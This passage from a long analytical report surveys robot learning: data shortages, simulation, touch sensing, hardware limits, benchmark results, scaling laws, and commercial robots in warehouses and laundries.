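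Many operators recording data at the same time could close Goldberg's 100,000-year gap much sooner. One hundred thousand years is 877 million hours. If each operator recorded 2,000 hours a year, 44,000 of them could finish in ten years. At $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $18 billion, not including the cost of any robots. That is a lot to spend on a method that might not work, but the largest technology companies could afford it.

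Companies can spend less on data collection by doing it without a robot. Generalist uses thousands of collection devices as well as robots, and people can demonstrate tasks to its latest model with a pair of simple hand-held grippers. Someone using the grippers still works in real time, but can take them to a bakery or a laundromat and doesn't have to control a robot remotely.

### Simulation, video and learned world models

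A simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. It can run many scenes at once, reset them instantly and record every movement. Goldberg accepts that simulated practice works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but considers it unreliable for manipulating objects. When a gripper closes on a glass, the result depends on where the edges touch, how much each surface bends, and friction that changes with microscopic roughness. All of these are very hard to measure. A simulation that is wrong by less than a millimetre may look realistic, yet a robot trained in it may drop the glass.

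Mixing simulated data with real data reduces the problem. The newsletter It Can Think describes an experiment in which Nvidia researchers and colleagues used ten real demonstrations of each task on a humanoid to create 1,000 simulated ones. Its author doubts that developers can keep up this ratio indefinitely.

Video of people shows real physics but doesn't record exactly how they move. A film of someone opening a jar, for example, doesn't include the angle of each joint or how hard the fingers pressed. Goldberg does not expect anyone to be able to recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. The amount of video is also limited. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, which would fill only a third of the gap even if every minute showed useful handwork.

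The humanoid makers Tesla and Figure are relying on video to train their robots. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing chores such as folding T-shirts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks they are collecting the wrong data. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that even perfect records of how hands move leave out most of what hands feel.

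A learned world model is a network that predicts what a robot's cameras would see after a given movement. It learns regularities from video, so engineers do not have to write down the physics. The model in *DreamDojo* (2026) learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video. After further training on robot data, it can generate an interactive scene at ten frames a second for over a minute. A robot could practise there without breaking anything. But a network trained on video must estimate forces and friction from how things look, and its estimates may be wrong in the same cases where a simulator's are.

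Goldberg would rather collect data from robots that earn money, as Ambi and the robot taxi company Waymo do. Their robots handle one kind of job, people help when the robots get stuck, and the recordings improve the next version. Ambi has expanded from sorting parcels to stacking them, which takes quite different skills. To make such robots reliable enough to sell, Goldberg recommends combining learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", in which programmers calculate movements from geometry and physics.

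It is hard to get varied enough data to start training robots. Factories had more than four million industrial arms in 2023, but most repeat the same few movements. Robots that did many different jobs would produce this data, but nobody can sell such robots until they have been trained on it.

### The dispute over whether the substitutes suffice

The newsletter It Can Think estimated how long all these sources together would take to supply 2 trillion tokens, about the amount used to train Llama 2, an early language model from Meta. If a robot records ten frames a second and each frame is worth one token, one robot would need about 6,300 years of continuous work. The newsletter raised the total to 70,000 robot-years because much of the robot's time would produce nothing useful. It then divided by 1,000 for a large fleet, by ten for simulation and by ten for human video, which left 0.7 years.

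The final two divisions overstate how much simulation and video would help. The newsletter assumes ten years of simulation and ten years of video for every robot-year, which adds up to 21 years of data, not 100. The project would therefore take 3.3 years instead of 0.7. The newsletter's broader conclusion, that a rich company could finish within a few years, still holds. If simulation and video contributed nothing, the same fleet would need 70 years.

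The estimate depends even more on how many tokens a frame is worth. The newsletter It Can Think counts each frame as one token because successive frames look nearly identical, though an image usually takes up hundreds of tokens. At 100 useful tokens a frame, the estimate falls from 70,000 robot-years to 700, which is 12 times what Generalist had in April 2026. But It Can Think concedes that contact between gripper and object may be the hard part. Robots would then need far more real data, because simulation and video are weakest on contact. A reader of the newsletter also asked whether each type of robot would need its own 2 trillion tokens, because picking up a cup with a different hand is a different movement.

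Generalist announced in November 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data", when it had about 30 years of data compared with Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years. Both sides have a commercial interest in the question, since Generalist trains robot models and Goldberg's company sells robots that combine learning with engineering. The wider field is also split. According to The Robot Report, roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarised a heated debate between the two approaches in a companion article to Goldberg's. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only how soon.

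### Computing power at one per cent of the frontier

Epoch AI compared the computing power used to train robot models with that used to train frontier models, the largest AI models of any kind. It found 26 robot models that had performed manipulation tasks in the real world and whose training compute it could estimate, and fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the five largest when they came out. In August 2025 the trend stood at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1% of the trend for frontier models. It had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018, about as fast as the frontier trend, so robot models were not catching up.

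The 1% figure overstates the training done specifically for robots in one respect, because Epoch counts all the training behind any part of a model that affects the robot's movements, including the training of a language model that someone else built. The largest amount of robot-specific training was about 10²³ FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. Grok 4, a language model released a month later, took 5,000 times as much.

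In another respect the figure may be too low, because Epoch left out models whose training compute it could not estimate closely enough, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. Under the same counting rule, a policy built on a frontier language model would come close to 100% without any additional robot training. The comparison is therefore a better measure of training on physical tasks if it counts only the robot-specific part.

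Epoch infers that developers cannot yet make good use of more computing power. Many of the best manipulation models come from laboratories that train much larger language models, so these laboratories already have enough chips to train larger robot models. They may lack the robot data to justify a larger training run. Generalist's figures support this explanation. Its equipment can process 6.85 years of recordings a day, so a single pass through GEN-0's dataset takes four and a half days, while collecting that dataset at 10,000 hours a week would take half a year.

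The same 1% may also be a reason to expect sudden progress. If enough good data became available, developers could increase training compute a hundredfold with existing chips, rather than over the three years the past trend implies. Epoch calls this possibility a compute overhang. There is some evidence that robot policies would benefit from more compute: Generalist's models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) stopped improving as the data grew, but those with six and seven billion kept improving.

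Besides the shortage of data, the need for fast responses may also keep robot models small. A policy that runs on a chip inside the robot and has to respond many times a second cannot be as large as a language model in a data centre. To the extent that response time limits model size, more data would close only part of the size gap between robot models and language models.

### Hands and the sense of touch

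A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can bend, and about 17,000 touch sensors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Some sensors respond to steady pressure and others to changes, including the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons add a sense of how hard the arm is pushing.

Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

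Most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that move together and apart, a design from the 1960s. The German manufacturer Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers with enough strength, toughness and working life for industrial use. A year later, Newman cited hands with as many as 27 degrees of freedom and fingertips with thousands of touch sensors, several times the human number, although these sensors did not survive heavy use.

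Brooks's main objection concerns the data that robots learn from, so better hands would not remove it. Learning from huge datasets succeeded with speech, pictures and text, but people already had good ways of recording each of these. Speech recognition borrowed methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve the parts of a voice that listeners need. Image-recognition networks copied part of the structure of the visual cortex, and text was already a recording. Nobody has developed a comparable way to store, transmit and play back touch, so Brooks thinks that companies training robots on video alone will waste their money.

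One reader replied that sceptics had similarly argued that a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to, and language models then mastered it from text alone. This precedent shows that a machine can learn a skill despite lacking a sense. Text turned out to contain enough information about the world, but that doesn't show that video contains enough about force.

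Some researchers are trying to record the missing data. In a system from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, parallel to their own hand. The robot's fingers copy the person's movements and record what they touch, while the person feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks thinks this is better than video alone but still captures far less than a human hand senses.

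### Balance, heat, batteries and response time

Most legged humanoids have to balance actively and fall if their motors stop. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized one when it is walking. Small humanoids are much safer because the energy released in a fall rises quickly with size. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and its weight starts twice as high, so its fall releases about 16 times the energy.

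When a robot's motors stop, it is often because they have overheated. According to Understanding AI, Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, could until recently carry a box of a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most before it had to cool for half an hour or more. After improvements, it can work for five to 15 minutes and then has to stop for ten. Unitree builds its robots cheaply, so other companies' robots may do better.

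A larger battery lets a robot work longer but adds weight for its motors to carry. Factories can avoid this trade-off with robots that swap their own batteries, as UBTECH's Walker S2 does on the production line, according to Scientific American. Newman notes that wheeled robots can carry more weight and are less likely to fall than legged ones, but cannot climb stairs, step over clutter or lean into a cupboard. These abilities matter less in warehouses than in homes.

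Balance and grip also require fast control. Robot controllers typically read the sensors and adjust the motors hundreds of times a second. At 200 cycles a second, a robot that waited a tenth of a second for a data centre to reply would miss 20 cycles. It therefore has to run its fastest control on its own chips, which draw on the same battery as the motors. It can leave slower decisions, such as what to cook, to a larger model in the data centre.

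Robots are also limited by memory. A robot's sensors can produce a terabyte of data a day, far more than its policy can hold in context. Physical Intelligence's most recent model compresses its observations into text and can retain up to 15 minutes of them, which is long enough to make a sandwich but not to rebuild an engine.

### What existing hardware can already do

Robots fail at some tasks that their hardware could perform. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event, apparently under remote human control. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software was not. The robot's sensors must have been good enough too, because a remote operator sees only what the cameras show and usually gets little or no touch feedback. The operator also has a lifetime of experience with cups and bottles, which the robot's policy lacks.

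Teleoperation can reveal weak hardware too. Researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a humanoid robot copies an operator's whole-body movements. The operator could make the robot do a wide range of things, but its motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially when it crouched. Because of this hardware limit, no improvement in the policy would enable that robot to work as a floor layer.

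There is also evidence that robots need less touch sensing than Brooks supposed. According to Benjie Holson, robots trained by remote demonstration cannot sense touch or measure force at the wrist, have little control over individual fingers, and are accurate only to between one and three centimetres. He thought this was good enough for folding towels, and chose 15 household challenges that would require more. Within three and a half months, Physical Intelligence had completed ten of them by the same method. Its robots turned a sock inside out and peeled an orange without force sensing.

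This counts against the strongest form of Brooks's claim. When a reader suggested that slow robots might still be useful, Brooks answered that current approaches would not be able to learn the tasks at all, and that speed was not the issue. He was wrong about at least some delicate tasks. However, Physical Intelligence relied on remote demonstrations, and Brooks was mainly criticizing companies that train on video.

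The robots also took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly every task, and failed about half the time. The woman with numb fingertips lit her match, but took four times as long. Touch may often matter less to whether someone can do a task at all than to how quickly and reliably they can do it, and employers care about both speed and reliability.

Some tasks seem to require touch because cameras cannot see what the hand is doing. Brooks gives the example of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag and picking out the right object by feel. A plumber working behind a basin has a similar problem. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity was very different from what factory work or nursing demands.

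### How much robots need

These comparisons measure how much data robots lack, which may be more than they need. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years represents the text and images used to train vision-language models, and nobody has shown that robots need as much. A language model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, most of which a cleaning robot would not need. A ten-year-old can wash dishes and tie shoelaces after fewer than 90,000 hours of life, less than a fifth of the hours in GEN-1's dataset. If Erdil is right that brains have a better method of learning, a robot will need more experience than a child, but his argument does not establish how much more.

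It is also hard to know what hardware a task requires before a robot has done it. The human hand has 17,000 touch sensors, but a robot might need only 50, or none, to load a dishwasher. One robot has peeled an orange without force sensing, which nobody knew was possible beforehand.

Earlier training can also reduce the data needed for each new task. Li Yuan reports that Generalist's GEN-1.5 will attempt a task lasting three to 12 seconds after a single demonstration, with no further training, whereas the sock task took eight hours of data. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do, so the reduction depends on the enormous dataset used in earlier training.

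The closest thing to a measurement of need is Generalist's scaling law, a formula for how a policy's errors shrink as its data grows:

L = (D꜀ / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the initial training data, and L is the error when the policy predicts the next movement in a given group of tasks. Researchers find the constants D꜀ and α by experiment. Ten times as much data would cut the error by a fifth if α were 0.1, and by half if it were 0.3. A company can use the formula to decide whether another million hours of recordings would be worth buying, but not to work out how small the error must be before a robot can mend a tap in a stranger's kitchen.

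## Experiments with robots that learn

Researchers test robots by having them attempt real tasks and counting the successes. Since late 2025, robots have learned a wide range of household and factory tasks from a few hours of demonstrations per task. They do much worse with unfamiliar objects, rooms and instructions. Few researchers measure how fast or how long a robot can work without help.

### How developers build and test a robot foundation model

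Most developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from pictures and text to recognise objects and follow instructions. They then turn it into a vision-language-action model by training it on recordings of robots at work. Each recording contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "stack the bowls", and the network learns to predict the next movement. According to Epoch AI, some developers instead start with a world model and derive the robot's movements from its predictions.

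Developers then fine-tune the model by recording demonstrations of one task on the robot that will do it and training the model further on them. This was still standard practice in late 2026. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload data and fine-tune the company's models for their own robots.

Testing the policy is slow because someone has to set out the objects, start the robot, note whether it finishes in time and put everything back for each trial, so most experiments are small. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers, which typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and none of which gave a margin of error. If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Arkhangelskiy calculates that reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points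 between two policies just by counting successes would take 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials.

### The Robot Olympics

Physical Intelligence tested its robots on household challenges set by Benjie Holson. This is more informative than most company demonstrations, in which the company chooses the tasks, though Physical Intelligence still ran and scored the trials itself. It fine-tuned its π0.6 model on each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. On average, the robots completed the task in 52% of trials and got 72% of the way through, according to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

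The robots completed the hardest task in three of the five categories: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. They could not complete the hardest task in the other two because of their hardware. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that robots had completed nearly all his challenges about 15 months sooner than he expected. He puts their current level at "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". He then set harder challenges, including separating an egg yolk, hammering in a nail and putting a duvet in its cover. Some readers had complained that the robots waved a sponge around without really cleaning, so he also added wiping up a ketchup spill without leaving residue. Robots are allowed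 ten times as long as a person takes, which is 46 minutes for the duvet.

Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data. The model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average. The company concludes that Moravec's paradox is largely a problem of missing data. It reasons that people do not write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words.

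The comparison supports this explanation, since adding robot data raised the success rate from zero to just over half. It is weaker evidence against the claim that physical skill is inherently harder to build, because the successful model needed a large amount of robot data before it saw any of the tasks and still failed in almost half the trials.

Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared models first trained on many tasks with models trained on only one, in about 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The researchers compared models within the same session, without the evaluators knowing which was running, and ran 50 to 200 trials per condition. Arkhangelskiy considers this the most rigorous evaluation of real robots to date. After fine-tuning, the models first trained on many tasks did better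 and needed only a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task.

### Generalist's rise from 64% to 99%

In April 2026, Generalist AI announced that its average success rate had risen from 64% with GEN-0 to 99% with GEN-1. These averages match the three tasks for which the company published separate comparisons:

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
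| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each result. Its earlier training used recordings of people wearing sensors and no robot data, so it had to learn both the task and the robot's body from that hour of data. Generalist also changed the training method and let the robots learn from their own practice, so the improvement over GEN-0 did not come from more data alone.

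GEN-1 was also faster than earlier models, folding a box in 12 seconds instead of about 34, and it could work faster than the people who had demonstrated the task. It also recovered from some mistakes that were not in its training data. For example, when something knocked a washer out of its grip, the robot might put the washer down and pick it up again, or adjust it with its other hand.

Generalist AI also published long runs without human intervention, in which robots packed 1,800 blocks, folded 200 boxes and folded 86 T-shirts in a row. At 95% confidence, 86 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 3.4%, whereas 1,800 show that it is below 0.2%. Both figures assume that the company did not pick its best run out of many.

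Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests. It acknowledges that GEN-1 has not reached 99% on everything the company has tried, and that some jobs would require even greater reliability or speed. The results show that a robot can become very reliable at a repetitive task after brief training on it, but not how well the same robot would do in a kitchen it had never seen.

### Why long chores need almost perfect steps

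Even a small failure rate becomes a serious problem when a chore has many steps. Suppose a chore has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent of each other. The chance of completing the chore is the success rate per step multiplied by itself ten times:

- At 95% per step, the robot completes the chore 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.
- At 99.9% per step, it completes the chore 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% of the time.

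To get from 60% to 99%, developers have to reduce failures from one step in 20 to one in 1,000.

A robot can achieve much of this improvement by recovering from its mistakes. If a robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time notices every failure and gets one more try, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes the ten-step chore 98% of the time. A second try only helps when the mistake can be undone, so a robot can recover from dropping a sock but not from dropping an egg.

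Even a 99% success rate on whole chores may not be enough to leave a robot unsupervised. At that rate, a robot given 30 chores a day would fail about once every three days. That might be acceptable if it left a towel unfolded, but not if it left a tap running.

### Unfamiliar homes, robots and tasks

Most demonstrations use a robot that developers have fine-tuned for one task in one place. Epoch AI therefore regards transfer to other tasks and places as the main bottleneck, and warns against assuming that a robot can do this unless its developer has shown it.

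In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested whether robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots ran its π0.5 model, which was trained on data from about 104 homes. They did better as the number of training homes increased. With all the training homes included, they did about as well as robots whose model had also trained on data from the test homes, although they still made mistakes. This is encouraging because 104 is a tiny fraction of the world's homes.

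*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a similar test that the humanoid maker Figure ran in September 2026. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. With the company's latest model, Helix 2.5, they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Data from people seems to help robots cope with new surroundings, but even with Helix 2.5 they failed to finish the task almost half the time.

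Some evidence also suggests that skills can transfer between robots. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms. The model had learned folding only on much smaller, hobby-grade arms, though it had used the industrial arms for other tasks. If this works widely, developers won't have to collect a complete new dataset for every type of robot.

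In all these tests, the robots had already practised the tasks themselves. New tasks are harder, as academic benchmarks show.

### Independent benchmarks

Success rates are much lower in tests that robot companies do not run. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies on 18 real tasks, such as stacking bowls, inserting a charger and hanging mugs. No company took part in the official evaluation. Each policy attempted each task ten times, and three evaluators scored the recordings without knowing which policy had produced them. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials. It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but never inserted the charger.

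Expert operators controlling the same robots remotely succeeded at every task, so the policies were what limited the robots.

Chen and colleagues provided about an hour of demonstrations per task, the same amount that GEN-1 needed to reach its 99% success rates. Several differences could explain the large gap in results. Generalist chose its own tasks and had already trained its model on far more data. The RoboDojo team fine-tuned other developers' models, and its real-world results don't include GEN-1 or Physical Intelligence's newer models. The low scores show how hard it is to get reliable work from publicly available models, but they may understate what the leading companies can do.

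The benchmark also has 42 simulated tasks, on which the team tested 30 policies. The table gives the highest success rate that any policy achieved in each category:

| Simulated tasks | Best policy | Expert operators |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | 9% | 88% |
| Precise movements | 12% | 64% |
| Long sequences of steps | 15% | 74% |
| Remembering earlier events | 12% | 74% |
| Following unfamiliar instructions | 2% | 80% |

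The last row shows the most direct test of transfer to new tasks. The robots had practised the necessary skills, such as grasping, but almost always failed when they had to apply them to a goal that was not in the training data. Scores also fell when the team varied the background, lighting, clutter and objects, from 22 to less than 2 out of 100 for the policy with the best overall results. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), robot policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's position and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background.

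Scores are similarly low on long household chores. In Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge, which simulates such chores, the leading team completed 12.4% of the tasks in the held-out test, according to the challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

A success rate means little without details of the test. In *RoboDojo*, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 1.7% of real trials and did worse than π0.5. In *LM-X* (2026), it succeeded in 50.7% and did better than π0.5 (36.4%). The *LM-X* test used seven different tasks on four robots, with 20 trials per task. It was run by the developers of a new model, also called LM-X, which did best at 73.5%. All three models had the same task data, but LM-X's developers also chose how to fine-tune the other two.

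### Speed and the need for help

Benchmarks for general-purpose robot policies usually measure success under new conditions rather than speed, safety or repeatability, as *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* notes. Arkhangelskiy, of Positronic Robotics, measured speed by having a robot arm move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Across about 990 runs, 396 of them by human operators, the best of four public models took about seven times as long per object as a person controlling the same arm. The gap would be larger for someone working by hand, because remote control slows people down.

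The robots also needed frequent help. Positronic's slides for *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) put the average time between human interventions at about four minutes.

Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but does not consider this the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is two and a half times an eight-hour shift, so the longer hours would fully compensate only if the robot were no more than two and a half times slower. A robot seven times slower would do about a third of a worker's daily output. In a home, a slow robot could be useful while its owner is out, but not if it needs help every four minutes.

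### The World Humanoid Robot Games

More than 2,000 robots competed at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, lists improvements over the previous year. The 100-metre record fell from 21.5 seconds to 8.64, the 1,500-metre record from over six and a half minutes to under two and a half, and the standing high jump rose from 0.96 metres to 3.4.

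An engineer at the organisation that built the winning robot sprinter attributed the improvement to stronger joints, better batteries, lighter materials and better control software, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Robot bodies can therefore improve very quickly, at least for running and jumping.

The robots had much more trouble with anything beyond running. Only one team completed the 4 × 100-metre relay, and it took more than four minutes, whereas four 100-metre runs at the record pace would take 35 seconds. A team member told Global Times that passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges because the robots could easily collide on the narrow track. Several sprinters, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, and staff carried almost all the runners away on stretchers, according to Associated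 Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026).

Twenty-one events simulated work in places such as homes, hotels, shops and factories, with some runs lasting 20 to 30 minutes. In the home event, robots had to tidy objects, handle clothes, respond to new instructions and then resume what they had been doing. These tasks are closer to real chores than the sprint is. However, the rules allowed remote control in the work events, counting it half as much as autonomous operation, so a medal doesn't prove that a robot worked alone. According to People's Daily, one robot working autonomously installed 18 screws in five minutes, or about one every 17 seconds.

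Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told the Associated Press that true progress would mean humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and producing real economic value.

### Scaling laws for robots

Generalist's formula is a scaling law that relates prediction errors to the amount of data. Other scaling laws describe how performance improves with more parameters or more computing power. If a law like Generalist's also held for success at real tasks, forecasters could estimate how much data robots would need.

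*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) was the first broad survey of the evidence. It covered 327 papers on robots that used foundation models or language models, and 13% of the papers included some test of scaling. Success at robot tasks improved with data, model size and computing power, and it improved faster than performance on language tasks.

In some earlier research, error appears to fall much faster with more training data for robots than for language models. For language models, the exponent for data is about 0.095, so ten times as much data reduces the error by about 20%. In an October 2024 study of robots, the exponents for the number of training objects and environments ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, so a tenfold increase would reduce the error by between 64% and 86%. The same study found that varied objects and environments mattered more than additional demonstrations.

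The figures are not directly comparable, however. The language exponent describes errors in predicting text, while the robot exponents describe performance on particular tasks. A robot learning to pick up cups may improve rapidly when trained on more kinds of cup, but that is weak evidence of how well it would learn all the chores in a house. The survey's evidence was also limited. Sartor and Thompson fitted some curves to only three data points, and all their results on computing power came from one paper.

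Generalist has since tested scaling on far more data. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes the company's GEN-0 model as a proof of concept, showing that more pre-training data and computing power led to better results after fine-tuning. This makes it more likely that robots will keep improving as companies collect more data.

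### How fast different skills improve

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, by the time a skilled person needs, that the model can complete with a 50% chance of success. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared progress in several fields:

| Field | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
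| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

Self-driving is the only physical task in the comparison, and it involves navigation rather than manipulation. Its slow progress fits the view that physical skills take longer to automate, but one company's cars are weak evidence about robots in general. Computer use is a cognitive task, though it can require some of the same visual precision as physical work. In one benchmark's error analysis, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined.

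METR warns that its estimates are noisy and that benchmarks are probably easier than real work, because developers can cheaply run and score them and then train models to do better on them. On its more recent page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still draws mainly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and predicts that horizons will differ greatly between fields.

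The length of the lag would depend heavily on the doubling time. Suppose robots could complete ten-minute manipulation tasks half the time and needed to reach eight-hour tasks. Their time horizon would have to double between five and six times, which would take less than two years if it doubled every four months, as in software, but more than nine years if it doubled every 20 months, as in Tesla's cars. METR has not measured the doubling time for manipulation.

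## Robots in commercial use

Some robots already do physical work for paying customers. Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works*, which Epoch AI published in February 2026, covers robots' performance on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, it assesses the best available robot of any shape on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and how well it handles new places and objects. It leaves out robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator, and therefore most industrial robots now in use.

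They placed each task at one of five stages:

| Stage | What robots have done | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
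| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot | Real work within a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production | Commercial work of proven economic value | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks have reached the pilot or production stage, compared with only one of the 11 manipulation tasks.

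The stages depend partly on how Rivière and Denain defined the tasks. Robots have cooked meat, omelettes and shrimp, usually with ingredients that people had prepared. But their definition of cooking also requires a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted. With a less demanding definition, cooking might have moved up a stage. Furniture assembly is further off by any definition. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held one type of plank in place while a person put in all the screws.

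The assessment is also ten months old. Generalist's 99% success rates and Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes came later, so folding laundry and tidying may now be closer to commercial use than the table shows.

### Warehouses

Amazon automated the movement of goods long before it tried to automate picking them up. In 2012 it bought Kiva, a company whose low robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. The worker no longer has to walk to the shelves but still picks out each item by hand. By October 2026, Amazon had over a million robots. Most of them moved things around, and only a few thousand were arms that could grasp products or parcels, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

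Vulcan, one of these arms, has force sensors and can reach into a crowded fabric compartment and push other items aside. The top compartments are about 2.4 metres up, so employees need a ladder to reach them. Amazon uses Vulcan for the highest and lowest compartments and has employees work on the middle ones, which The Robot Report calls the "power zone". According to Amazon, the robot can handle about three quarters of the company's products at a speed comparable to a person's, and signals an employee for help with the rest.

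Rivière and Denain set a reliability of over 99% as the standard for warehouse picking, and interviews with roboticists led them to believe that robots were meeting it. But Huxiu reports that Vulcan removed the item in only 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) between January and March 2025. It also passed about 19% of requests to people without trying, because it could not plan a way to get the item out. If it attempted all the others, it completed about 74% of requests (0.81 × 0.909). Vulcan may have improved since then, but the 99% figure probably describes easier jobs.

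When a robot fails to pick an item, a person has to spend time picking it instead. The shelves also have to make another trip, to a station with a human worker, which adds to the traffic on the warehouse floor.

*Stow* (2025) describes an Amazon robot that puts items away. Observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. The robot was very successful when it could slide an item into free space or stack it on top of others. It did worse when it first had to sweep other items aside, because its movements depended on how those items reacted to being pushed.

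Boston Dynamics' Stretch has a simpler job, unloading heavy cardboard boxes from shipping containers. Rivière and Denain report that it works in the clothing retailer Gap's warehouses, apparently faster than people. The roboticists they interviewed put its reliability at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. But it works unaided only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right container.

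Even after a successful trial, a robot can take years to come into wide use. Amazon's trial of its Vulcan robot in Spokane, Washington, had grown from six robots to 30 by 2025 (Leonida, 2025). Fortune (2025) expected Amazon to install more in the United States and Germany in 2026. By October 2026, Amazon was planning to expand Vulcan's use in 2027 and expected to more than double its total number of grasping arms during 2026.

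Companies stop using other robots soon after launching them. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025. Four months later, it stated in a note added to its announcement, Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025), that it no longer used the system in its operations.

### Laundry, food delivery and underwater inspection

DYNA Robotics sells arms that fold towels and napkins for commercial laundries. The hardest part of folding napkins is separating one from the pile and recovering when the gripper picks up several, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). DYNA's first model, DYNA-1, uses a second network to score the robot's progress, which helps it correct such mistakes. The company says the robot could fold napkins at a customer's site where it had never trained.

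Rivière and Denain consider DYNA's record the strongest evidence of sustained work in laundry folding. At Monster Laundry, DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. About 2,000 towels failed, or 22 a day, which is tolerable because someone can fold them again.

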